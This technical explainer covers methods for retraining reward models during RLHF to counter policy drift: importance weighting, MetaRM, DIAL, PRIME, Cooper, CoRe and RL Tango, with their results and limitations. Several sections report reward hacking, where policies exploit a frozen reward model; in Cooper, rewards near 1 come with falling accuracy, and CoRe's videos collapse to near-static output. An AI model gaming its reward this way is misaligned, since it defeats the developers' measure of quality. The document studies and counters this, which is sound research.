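Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓ over pairs written by the original policy, π₁. At step t, developers need the average over pairs that the current policy, πₜ, would write. For any policy π, the probability of drawing the prompt, sampling these two responses and seeing a person prefer w is proportional to

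P(s) × π(w | s) × π(l | s) × P(w preferred to l | s)

Only the two middle factors depend on the policy. Changing the policy does not change the prompts, and a person's judgement of a given pair does not depend on which model wrote it. Dividing this probability under πₜ by the same probability under π₁ therefore cancels the first and last factors and leaves the importance weight:

weight = [πₜ(w | s) × πₜ(l | s)] / [π₁(w | s) × π₁(l | s)]

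Multiplying the loss on each old comparison by its weight and averaging gives the same expected loss as collecting new comparisons from πₜ. To compute the weights, the developer only has to run the old responses through both language models, since each can compute the probability of any text.

Suppose a policy writes either short or long summaries. The original policy writes a long one 25% of the time and the current policy 75% of the time, but the short and long summaries themselves have not changed. A long summary is now three times as likely as before, and a short one is a third as likely. A comparison between two long summaries therefore gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9, one between two short summaries gets 1/9, and one between a short and a long summary gets 1.

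Suppose readers want more detail in short summaries and less in long ones, and split evenly when they compare a short summary with a long one. The reward model can't represent this because it can learn only a single bonus, θ, for the longer summary in any pair.

| Comparison | Number in old data | Longer summary wins | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted wins for longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
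| Both short | 900 | 900 | 1/9 | 100 | 100 |
| One short, one long | 600 | 300 | 1 | 600 | 300 |
| Both long | 100 | 0 | 9 | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,200 | | 1,600 | 400 |

Without weights, the longer summary wins 75% of the comparisons, so the best fit is θ = ln 3, or about 1.10. That bonus would push a policy that already writes long summaries to write even longer ones. With weights, the longer summary wins only 25%, and θ becomes −1.10. On average, 1,600 new pairs from the current policy would give the same numbers as the weighted data.

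But reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 100 actual judgements now count as 900. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 1,600 weighted comparisons are only about as precise as 294 equally weighted ones.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reweighted model's excess error. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, W, and shrinks as the number of comparisons, N, grows. Part of the bound is proportional to W/√N, so keeping that part constant when W rises from 1 to 9 would take 81 times as many comparisons.

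Reweighting cannot supply judgements about outputs that are missing from the old data. If the current policy starts writing summaries as bulleted lists and none of the old summaries has that form, there are no comparisons of bulleted summaries to reweight. This can happen even though language models always meet the condition that importance weighting requires in principle, which is only that the old policy gave some probability to every output the new one can write.

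A finite dataset is more restrictive. If the original policy wrote a bulleted list once in a billion responses, a dataset of half a million responses would probably contain none. If it did contain one, and the current policy now wrote such lists half the time, that response would have a probability ratio of 500 million, and one annotator's choice would dominate the reward model.

### Controlling the weights in long texts

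Weights can become extreme even if the current policy writes familiar kinds of output. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes in token probabilities compound. If every token in two 106-token responses is 10% more likely under the current policy, the weight for the pair is 1.1²¹², or about 600 million. If every token is 10% less likely, the weight is about one in five billion.

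Ackermann and colleagues control this in two ways. Relative weighting replaces the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability, so the ratio cannot exceed 10. Flattening raises the weight to a power η between 0 and 1. An η of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, while an η of 0 makes every weight 1, which restores the ordinary reward model.

The language-model experiments use η = 0.001. Flattening alone reduces a weight of 600 million to 1.02. With relative weighting added, no comparison can count more than 1.0023 times its normal amount. Very small weights still reduce a comparison's influence somewhat, since a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes about 0.79. In practice, the method therefore works mainly by slightly discounting old comparisons that the current policy is very unlikely to produce.

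Flattening reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. Ackermann and colleagues liken their setting to a geometric mean of the tokens' probability ratios. For two 106-token responses, that mean would correspond to an η of about 0.005, so their setting flattens the weights even more. The exact derivation applies to the unflattened weights, which they used only in the toy problem of points on a plane, where three rounds brought the policy close to the best one available.

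### Retraining in stages

The procedure repeats in stages, with one new reward model for each.

1. Sample pairs of responses from the original policy, collect preferences, and fit the first reward model with every weight equal to 1.
2. Train the policy against this reward model for a fixed number of samples, with a penalty on KL divergence from the policy at the start of the stage.
3. Compute how likely each old response is under the new policy, and fit a new reward model to the reweighted comparisons.
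4. Return to step 2 with the new reward model.

Standard RLHF always measures KL divergence from the original policy. Step 2 instead measures it from the later policy for which the developer reweighted the reward model, because the reward model should be most accurate around that policy.

Most of the experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a value network to predict rewards and uses those predictions to compute advantages. Because the reward model changes at each stage, Ackermann and colleagues reset the value network and the optimiser's stored state each time.

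Retraining the reward model every 100,000 training samples gave better final policies than retraining it every 50,000 or 25,000, though each setting was run only once. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that more frequent retraining did worse because the value network was too inaccurate just after each reset. Its error was still high for about the first 20,000 samples.

### Results and what explains them

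The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short replies to chatbot instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model replaced human annotators. This model, with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 278,000 pairs in each experiment and later measured how often the trained policy's outputs beat reference responses.

The baselines included ordinary PPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. For the largest model, the researchers replaced PPO with GRPO.

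| Task and model | PPO or GRPO | DPO | Reweighted reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The method had the highest win rate in every row, though its lead on chat was small. The first row is an average of three runs, and the others are from one run each. The full procedure took 653 minutes for Pythia 1B, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. In a single longer run, the win rate on summaries rose from 71.7% with three stages to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five.

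Another baseline, Weighted Preference Optimization, adds weights to DPO based on the current policy's probabilities, without dividing by the original policy's. A response that was always common therefore receives a large weight even if the policy has not moved towards it. Ackermann and colleagues show that these weights correct for drift only if the original policy gave every response the same probability. The method still beat plain DPO in some comparisons, including summaries by Pythia 1B, where it reached 47.0%.

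Reweighting seems to explain only part of the improvement over PPO. In single runs on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so about two-thirds of the three-stage gain came without changing the reward model.

ProRL, a concurrent method, also resets the reference point but does not reweight. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did. The remaining gain of up to 4.2 points is plausible evidence that reweighting helps, but repeated runs of the same method varied by a few points.

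The flattening exponent also had no clear effect. Across five two-stage settings, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% and did not rise or fall steadily with η. PPO's win rate was 64.4%. All five settings used heavily flattened weights, so the language-model experiments provide little evidence about how well the exact correction would work.

Another limitation is that the same reward model, used in place of human annotators, supplied the training labels and judged the results, so a high win rate means that the method recovered that model's preferences. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles and found a similar improvement, from 57.0% to 70.4%, but they did not test the method with people.

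The method also needs the original policy's probability for every response in the dataset. A developer who has kept the original model can compute these probabilities easily. Computing them would be harder for a collection like Meta's, which combined outputs from successive chat models with public data from other sources.

### Adding new outputs without new labels

Importance weighting uses the current policy's probabilities but not its outputs. Three earlier methods also retrain the reward model on those outputs, still without asking people to judge them. Two of them, Reward Learning on Policy (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*) and MetaRM (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *MetaRM*), are now mainly of historical interest. The third is DIAL (Wu and Choudhury, 2025, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*).

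| Method | New information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| New human comparisons | Current outputs and human judgements | People can judge the new outputs reliably |
| Importance weighting | Current probabilities of old responses | The old data includes enough outputs like the new ones |
| Reward Learning on Policy | Current outputs, which the policy's own agreement can label | The most common meaning among several outputs is the best |
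| MetaRM | Current outputs | Old comparisons that help to separate new outputs also help to rank them |
| DIAL | Current outputs | Good new outputs share features with good old ones |

Only the first row adds human judgements of new outputs. Suppose again that the current policy has begun to write bulleted lists, which never appear in the old comparisons. Without new labels, a developer would have the same data whether people liked the lists or disliked them. An algorithm can guess from people's preferences about other outputs, and it may often guess well, but more unlabelled lists cannot correct a wrong guess.

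Reward Learning on Policy creates its own preference labels. After one round of ordinary RLHF, the policy writes ten responses to each instruction. A smaller language model groups responses that mean the same thing, and the method keeps an instruction only if the largest group contains at least half of the responses. It takes the response in that group that the old reward model scores highest and labels it as preferred to a random response from another group. Lang and colleagues retrain the reward model on these synthetic pairs and the human-labelled pairs, then train a new policy starting from the original fine-tuned model.

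On AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following in which other language models simulate human judges, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%. The synthetic labels agreed with the simulated judges only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They may also have taught the reward model to favour longer responses, because the preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the others 449.

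Agreement among outputs is a reasonable guide to whether a factual answer is correct but a poor guide to the quality of a poem or a biography, and the method tended to discard instructions that asked for this kind of open-ended writing. It also relies on a majority vote of the policy's own responses, with no external check, so a mistake that most of the responses share becomes the preferred answer.

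A second version of the method does not use these labels and only trains the reward model to represent different responses to the same instruction similarly. It did slightly worse, at 49.1%.

Ackermann and colleagues later reimplemented the version with synthetic labels and found it less reliable. It did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, including summaries by Pythia 1B, where it averaged 57.1% against 62.9%. They had to write their own code and adjusted some settings, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that the original gain may not carry over to other tasks.

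MetaRM addresses a different symptom of drift. Dou and colleagues observed that as PPO training continued, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. These small differences give the policy little guidance about which response is better, so MetaRM tries to widen them using a measure J that increases with the average difference between the scores of new responses.

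Each update has two parts. The first makes a temporary change to the reward model's parameters that increases J on new outputs:

θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ)

Here η is the size of the step and has nothing to do with the exponent used for flattening. The second part computes the ordinary preference loss L on old human comparisons, but at the temporary parameters θ′, and uses its gradient to update the original ones:

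θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′)

where α is the learning rate. Dou and colleagues interpret this as giving more influence to old comparisons that also help the reward model to tell new outputs apart.

They applied MetaRM in repeated rounds to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, without collecting more comparisons. On 100 prompts that test harmlessness, human judges preferred the first-round policy on 48% and the original fine-tuned model on 20%. By the third round the figures were 72% and 6%. In the fourth round the new policy's share fell to 68%.

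A fall of four points on 100 prompts could easily be chance, but win rates also fell in the last round on helpfulness and summarisation, and GPT-4's verdicts showed the same pattern. Yet the reward kept rising in the fourth round of dialogue training. The developers could not use the reward to decide when to stop, so they still needed outside judges.

The likely weakness is that J measures only how far apart the scores are. If a reward model prefers the worse of two responses by 0.1 and training widens the gap to 1, J improves even though the mistake is more serious. Fitting the old comparisons should prevent some of these errors. Dou and colleagues showed that accuracy on old comparisons stayed about the same and score gaps between new outputs widened, but neither result establishes that the reward model ranked the new outputs correctly.

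DIAL instead trains the reward model to represent old and new outputs similarly. The reward model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A small network called a critic learns to separate the embeddings of old, labelled responses from those of new, unlabelled ones. The reward model's underlying language model learns to make the two sets hard to separate, while a third component learns to predict the human preferences in the old data. If the old and new embeddings overlap, a rule that separates good old responses from bad ones may also work for new responses.

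Wu and Choudhury support this with an upper bound on the error:

error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K/2) × W₁

K limits how quickly the reward can change as the text changes, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The argument for the method has a gap, because the bound uses the distance between the texts, which training the reward model cannot change, while DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. Training could bring the embeddings together by matching good new responses with bad old ones, and the reward model would then rank the new responses backwards.

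Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this risk. In their example, the old task is to pick a vegetable from a group of fruits, and the new one is to pick a fruit from a group of vegetables. A model could match fruits with vegetables instead of learning to find the odd one out. It would do well on the old task with a rule, such as "not fruit", that fails on the new one. They suggest making the unlabelled data more varied to discourage such shortcuts.

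Most of their experiments concern a change of subject or language. To test drift during training, they used 227 prompts from XSTest, a collection of questions, some of which a model should answer and some of which it should refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). After each pass of PPO over the prompts, they sampled one new response to each prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model.

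Over three runs, the policy improved faster than one trained against a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is the most direct test of the method against drift, but it is narrow because the policy had about 2 billion parameters and the score measured only whether it answered or refused when it should. A reward model can do well on that test without correctly ranking two helpful answers.

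## PRIME and Cooper: updating the reward model at every training step

On mathematics and coding problems, an answer key or a set of tests can label new outputs automatically, so developers can retrain a reward model on the policy's latest outputs at every training step without waiting for people to compare them. The reward model is still useful because it can make up for weaknesses in the answer key. PRIME, a method from February 2025, uses one because the key doesn't show which part of a solution went wrong. Cooper, from August 2025, uses one because the program that applies the key often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form.

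### Token rewards from outcome labels

If a solution goes wrong halfway through, a reward based only on the final answer penalises the sound first half as much as the mistake. A process-level verifier could separate the two, but it normally needs a label for every step. These labels come either from people, which is expensive, or from completing each partial solution repeatedly. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that the completions take about ten times as many samples for each step, which is too many to repeat throughout training.

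PRIME instead uses a form of reward from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model. Let p(y) be the probability it gives to a response y, and p₀(y) the probability that a second language model, the reference, gives to the same response. The score is

r(y) = β log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

where β is a scaling constant. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term for each token:

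rₜ = β log [p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / p₀(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

Developers train the reward model to give high totals to correct responses and low totals to incorrect ones, and this training also produces the token rewards without extra work. With β = 1, a token's reward is 0.69 if its probability is 0.4 under the reward model and 0.2 under the reference model, and −1.61 if those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5.

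The running total of these rewards has a useful interpretation:

r₁ + … + rₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

The expectation E is over the ways the reference model might complete the response from token t. The running total is therefore a prediction of the final score, weighted towards higher-scoring completions, and each token's reward is the change in that prediction. But the identity holds for any two language models, however badly trained, so it guarantees only that the token rewards are consistent with the reward model's score for the whole response. The tokens with the lowest rewards may not be the ones where the reasoning went wrong.

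The prediction also assumes that the reference model will finish the solution, so the prediction could become outdated as the policy improves. Cui and colleagues tried both the initial model and the current policy as the reference and found similar training rewards with each.

### One training step in PRIME

In the main experiments, the policy, the reward model and the reference all start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. They assign the same probabilities at first, so every token reward starts at zero.

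1. The policy writes several responses to each problem in a batch, four in the main runs.
2. An outcome verifier, which has access to the ground truth, labels each response as correct (1) or incorrect (0). A filter removes some problems according to how many of their responses were correct.
3. The reward model and the reference compute the token rewards for the remaining responses.
4. The reward model learns from the same responses. Its loss is −log σ(r(y)) for a correct response and −log(1 − σ(r(y))) for an incorrect one, with σ as in the Bradley–Terry model.
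5. The training algorithm combines the token rewards with the outcome labels and updates the policy.

Without discounting of later tokens, the advantage of token t in step 5 is

Aₜ = (outcome label − average label of the other responses) + (sum of the token rewards from t onwards, each minus a baseline from the other responses)

If two of the four responses to a problem are correct, the first bracket is +0.67 for each correct response and −0.67 for each incorrect one. The answer key therefore affects training both through the reward model's labels and directly through the advantage. If the reward model overrates a wrong response, the first bracket still lowers that response's advantage.

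However, the second bracket can outweigh the first. Cui and colleagues compare their token rewards to potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning by adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. That guarantee requires the added rewards to have the same total for every response to a problem. In PRIME they add up to r(y), which is larger for the responses the reward model favours, so an inaccurate reward model could still change what the policy learns. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a similar objection behind a rival method, PURE. Summing imperfect step rewards also sums their errors, and the policy can exploit steps whose scores are too high.

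The token rewards in step 3 come from the reward model before its update, so they are always one step out of date. Cui and colleagues also tried recomputing them after the update. This made the reward model more accurate, as expected on responses it had just trained on, but barely changed the training rewards.

### Online and frozen reward models

To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model called EurusPRM on 500,000 additional examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They then ran PRIME twice, once with EurusPRM frozen and once with it updated at every step. They paired correct and incorrect responses from the policy and measured how often the reward model scored the correct one higher.

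The frozen reward model started with high accuracy and gradually got worse, while the updated one improved. The run with updates also reached higher training rewards, as measured by the outcome verifier. Since both runs started from the same reward model, this is good evidence that the updates themselves helped. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the results appear only as curves.

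A third run skipped the advance training and started the reward model as a copy of the policy's initial model. It clearly outperformed both EurusPRM runs. Cui and colleagues suggest that this reward model suffered less from distribution shift because it had trained only on the current policy's outputs. If so, training the reward model in advance on a lot of data from other models can be worse than not doing so, at least when the policy's own outputs come with reliable labels. The size of the reward model mattered little. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

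PRIME also did better than training on outcome labels alone. After 240 steps, adding PRIME raised average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding tests from 36.1% to 37.8% with GRPO and from 35.8% to 39.4% with PPO. In a timing test, the reward model lengthened each step by 28%, from 531 to 680 seconds, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. These gains measure the value of having token rewards at all, not of updating them, which the EurusPRM runs measure. RL Tango later compared its own method, which trains a verifier by reinforcement learning, with PRIME.

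All of these runs still used the answer key when computing the advantage, so they provide little evidence on whether updating the reward model can protect a policy whose entire reward comes from that model.

### How Cooper chooses its training pairs

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ran that harder test. Its reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the problem, a reference answer and the policy's response as input. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is the policy's only reward apart from a small KL penalty.

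To train VerifyRM, Hong and colleagues had 11 language models answer 5,917 mathematics problems. They labelled the 65,087 responses once with Math-Verify, a rule-based program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, and once with Qwen3-4B, a language model acting as a judge. They kept the 58,738 on which the two agreed. This made the labels more reliable but discarded 5,883 responses that Math-Verify rejected and Qwen3-4B accepted. Many of these were probably correct answers in unusual formats, which are the cases where a learned verifier should be most useful.

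During reinforcement learning, the policy writes 16 responses to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. VerifyRM is then trained on one pair of responses per problem. The positive is chosen at random from the policy's responses that Math-Verify accepts. An assistant model creates the negative by rewriting the positive with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify accepts the result. The Bradley–Terry loss trains VerifyRM to raise the positive's score relative to the negative's. Problems without a valid pair are skipped in VerifyRM's training.

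Math-Verify's performance on VerifyBench, a public test set for verifiers, explains why it chooses the positives but does not supply the policy's reward.

| | Math-Verify accepts | Math-Verify rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 345 | 204 |
| Incorrect answers | 15 | 534 |

Its precision is 345/360, or 96%, and its recall is 345/549, or 63%. If it supplied the reward directly, it would penalise more than a third of correct answers. When it only chooses positives, missing a correct answer does no harm as long as it accepts another response to the same problem. With three correct responses among the 16, it would accept at least one about 95% of the time if its misses were independent. They are probably correlated, because the three responses share an answer and may share a format.

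The 96% figure also depends on the test set, in which half the answers are correct. If Math-Verify made errors at the same rates on a problem that the policy solves in 10% of attempts, only about 72% of the responses it accepts would be correct. The positives are therefore likely to be least reliable on the hardest problems.

Math-Verify is less reliable for checking the negatives. Of the 738 answers it rejected on VerifyBench, 204 (28%) were correct. The proportion among Cooper's negatives should be much smaller, because Cooper instructs the assistant to write a wrong solution. But if the assistant keeps the right answer and only changes its format, Math-Verify may mark it wrong and accept the pair, and VerifyRM will learn to score a correct response lower.

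### The collapse with a frozen reward model

Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems from the DeepMath mathematics dataset. They compared Cooper with a frozen VerifyRM and with using Math-Verify's rules directly as the reward. They report average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
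| Frozen VerifyRM | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Math-Verify | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy improved at first. Around step 120, its training reward jumped to nearly 1, and its accuracy on MATH500, one of the five tests, fell from 58% to below 52%. The policy had evidently found outputs that VerifyRM scored highly whether or not they were correct. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

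GRPO's method of computing advantages may have made the collapse worse. Learning stops when every response in a group gets the same reward, but VerifyRM's scores are continuous and rarely tie exactly. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a difference between 0.998 and 0.999 can produce as large an advantage as a difference between 0.1 and 0.9. Meaningless differences would then keep producing full-sized policy updates. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

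Cooper describes the Qwen model's drop in average score as a 16% relative decrease, but a fall from 54.93% to 38.91% is 16 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. The true drop may be larger, because the five test scores listed for that run average 29.2%, not 38.91%. The listed Llama scores match their reported average, which fell 13.7 points, or 36% in relative terms, so the conclusion that the frozen reward model failed does not depend on the Qwen discrepancy.

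### What the comparison supports

Cooper's advantage over the frozen reward model is large, but its advantage over Math-Verify is only 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. Hong and colleagues averaged scores over eight answers to each test problem, which reduces random variation in testing but not between training runs, and they do not report repeated runs. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, the Qwen model did slightly better with Math-Verify. When they rounded Cooper's scores to 0 or 1, its average fell to 57.86%, only 0.38 points above Math-Verify. It is therefore uncertain whether Cooper improves on the much simpler method of rewarding the policy with the rules Cooper already uses.

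Cooper's final accuracy on MATH500 was 58.05%, about the same as the policy trained with the frozen reward model had reached just before it collapsed. On that test, a developer could have done about as well by stopping the frozen-reward-model run early. Updating the reward model was valuable mainly because the run stayed stable, so nobody had to find the right moment to stop.

The reason for this stability is less clear. Hong and colleagues argue that VerifyRM adapts to the policy and removes opportunities to exploit it. But the negatives in its training pairs are edited versions of correct answers, not the policy's own exploits. If the policy starts producing meaningless text that VerifyRM accepts, Math-Verify should prevent that text from becoming a positive, but nothing in the procedure makes it a negative. PRIME handles this case more directly, because every response that passes the filter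 trains the reward model, and a meaningless one gets a label of 0.

Cooper's pairs could plausibly still help in at least two ways. The two responses in each pair address the same problem and have similar lengths, so VerifyRM may learn to rely more on the reasoning and the final answer than on superficial features. Alternatively, small changes to VerifyRM at every step may make any one exploit unreliable before the policy can learn it thoroughly. Training VerifyRM on pairs from the initial policy would help to distinguish these explanations, because its parameters would still change but none of the training pairs would come from the current policy.

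Another useful comparison would use the policy's highest-scoring wrong responses as negatives. Math-Verify could not select these safely because it would also mark many correct answers in unusual formats as wrong. Qwen3-4B might do better, since only 6 of the 497 answers it rejected on VerifyBench were correct. However, a policy could eventually learn to fool it as well.

VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7% while Cooper updated it, which Hong and colleagues reasonably present as evidence that the updates did not destabilise it. But the frozen version scored 89.42% on the same benchmark, and training against it ended in collapse. The two reward models had almost the same benchmark accuracy, yet the policies trained against them scored almost 20 points apart. As with the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues, accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict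 how well a reward model would hold up when a policy was optimised against it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise argues that developers should evaluate process-level verifiers by their effect on the policy's learning.

### CoRe and the limits of updating alone

Experiments on video generation suggest that a policy can exploit even a constantly updated reward model. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method called CoRe and tested it on Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, which generates video from text. The video model starts with random noise and gradually removes it, working on latents, which are compressed numerical representations of the video. Decoding latents into viewable frames is slow, so the reward model scores partly denoised latents directly. It consists of a small network, the reward head, attached to the generator's internal features.

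A generator can exploit this kind of reward model quickly. GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, but here the training algorithm computes which small changes to the latents would raise the score and adjusts the generator to produce them. With a frozen reward model and no other constraint, the score approached 0.95 within about 20 updates, and the videos had collapsed by step 100.

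An added loss that kept the generator close to real videos slowed this down. But over 1,000 steps, the reward still rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while dynamic degree, a measure of motion, fell from 68.1 to 27.8. Su and colleagues argue that retraining in occasional rounds, as Ackermann and colleagues do for language models, would be too slow in this setting.

CoRe updates the reward head five to ten times for every update of the generator, using newly generated latents each time. Each reward-head update involves a generated video g and two real videos for the same prompt, a preferred one x⁺ and a less preferred one x⁻. If ℓ is the reward head's score, the loss is

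log(1 + exp(ℓ(g) − ℓ(x⁺))) + 0.5 × log(1 + exp(ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ(x⁺)))

Su and colleagues call this a three-way objective because it uses three kinds of video. One Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward head to score the preferred real video above the generated one, and a second trains it to score the preferred real video above the less preferred one.

With the first term alone, the reward head could succeed by detecting tiny artefacts in generated videos. The generator would then learn to remove the artefacts without making better videos. The second term compares two real videos, so the reward head also has to learn something about quality. This term still provides a useful signal when generated videos become hard to tell from real ones.

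However, the first term always treats the generated video as worse than the preferred real one, even if a viewer would prefer the generated one. The preferences between real videos provide an external reference, but nobody judges the new outputs. The experiments don't include a run without the second term, so its separate contribution is unknown.

CoRe also changes how the generator is trained. The reward loss stops driving up a generated video's score once it matches the score of the corresponding real video, and another term brings its internal features closer to those of the real video. Su and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that also updated the reward head but always trained the generator towards a score of 0.9. The averages below cover six measures of video quality, including motion, sharpness and consistency between frames.

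| Model | Dynamic degree | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.1 | 81.4 |
| Updated reward head with fixed target, step 300 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| Same run, step 750 | 19.4 | 73.4 |
| CoRe, step 600 | 86.7 | 84.1 |

The simpler version improved the videos briefly and then made them almost static. Its smoothness and consistency scores rose as this happened, because a still video scores well on both. Updated reward heads gave real and generated videos similar scores of around 0.55, so the generator never reached the fixed target of 0.9 and the loss kept changing it. With CoRe's relative target, the reward loss was zero on 44% of the generator's updates. When both versions were trained for another 100 steps from the same checkpoint, dynamic degree was 56.9 with the fixed target and 69.4 with the relative one.

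On the full VBench evaluation, a standard set of tests for video generators, CoRe raised the total score from 83.96 to 84.92. However, the appendix lists two runs with the full generator objective whose six measures average only 81.0 and 81.4 at step 600, no better than the original model. The generator had received at most about 300 updates by then, since some of the 600 steps trained only the reward head. The simpler version still produced plenty of motion after 200 generator updates but had collapsed by 550, so a longer run would be needed to establish that CoRe doesn't collapse too.

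## RL Tango: training the verifier by reinforcement learning

The reward models in PRIME and Cooper output numerical scores and learn by supervised training on labelled responses. In May 2025, researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab proposed a different kind of verifier in *RL Tango* (Zha and colleagues, 2025). This verifier is a language model that assesses each step in writing before giving a verdict, and, like the generator, it learns by reinforcement learning. The researchers argue that this training improves the verifier's reasoning, and that sampling its verdicts makes them harder for the generator to exploit.

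### The two rewards

The generator divides its solution into marked steps and ends with an answer. The verifier reads the problem and the solution but not the answer key. It writes a short analysis of every step, labels the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a final verdict on the whole solution. A program checks the generator's answer against the key, and the verifier's reward is

r = (1 if the final verdict matches the key, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × format score

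The format score starts at 1 and falls if, for example, the verifier leaves out a justification or assesses the wrong number of steps. The reward doesn't depend on whether the step labels are right. Zha and colleagues expect the labels to improve anyway, because checking the steps carefully is a good way to reach the right verdict.

The paper's sample outputs show how loose this connection can be. In one, the generator counts the integers for which an expression has a real square root and answers 1,000. The verifier labels 7 of the 17 steps incorrect and rightly rejects the answer, but it gives the correct count as 899 instead of 901. A sound explanation would have earned the same reward. In another sample, the verifier points out wrong letters in a simple word puzzle and then marks the solution correct.

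The generator also receives two rewards. The first is 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The second is given for each step of its solution. In a solution with K steps, the generator earns +1/K for each step the verifier labels correct and −1/K for each step it labels incorrect. If the verifier rejects only the third step of a four-step solution, the step rewards are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25.

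Under GRPO, the answer-key rewards become advantages in the usual way. For the step rewards, the algorithm pools every step from every response in the group, subtracts the pool's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A token's step advantage is the sum of these standardised rewards from its own step to the end of the solution. The two advantages then combine as

A = (1 − α) × answer-key advantage + α × step advantage

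Suppose the group contains five four-step responses, two of which have the right final answer, and the verifier labels 15 of the 20 steps correct. A step labeled correct then counts for +0.58 and a step labeled incorrect for −1.73. If the solution above has a wrong final answer, its answer-key advantage is −0.82.

| Step | Verifier's label | Step reward | Step advantage | Combined, α = 0.1 | Combined, α = 0.001 |
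|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.73 | −0.82 |
| 2 | Correct | +0.25 | −0.58 | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Incorrect | −0.25 | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.58 | −0.68 | −0.82 |

The rejected step has the lowest advantage, as intended. Step 2's advantage also falls, because each token's advantage includes the rewards for later steps. Step 4's advantage falls the least, even though that step may build on the mistake.

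In longer solutions the verifier can have much more influence than α = 0.1 suggests, because the step advantage is a sum over steps. Dividing by K does not prevent this when the responses are equally long, since standardising cancels the division. In a group of 20-step solutions with the same proportions of correct steps and right answers, a solution with the right answer and 12 rejected steps would begin with a combined advantage of about −0.5, because the verifier's penalty would outweigh the reward for the right answer.

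Zha and colleagues divide by K so that training does not favor solutions with more or fewer steps, but pooling can reintroduce such a bias. If a group mixes four-step and eight-step solutions and the verifier accepts every step, the shorter solutions get positive step advantages at the start and the longer ones get negative step advantages.

### Keeping the joint training stable

The generator started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zha and colleagues first fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions written by a larger Llama model. They chose the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier because it accepts longer inputs. The verifier was initially worse at mathematics than the generator.

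An untrained verifier would give the generator misleading labels, so the verifier trained alone for 40 steps before its labels affected the generator. After that, the generator was updated three times for each verifier update, because the generator improved more slowly. For each verifier update, the current generator wrote one solution per problem, and the verifier wrote five assessments of that solution. GRPO then compared the rewards for the five assessments. The verifier therefore always trained on fresh solutions, which were labelled using the answer key.

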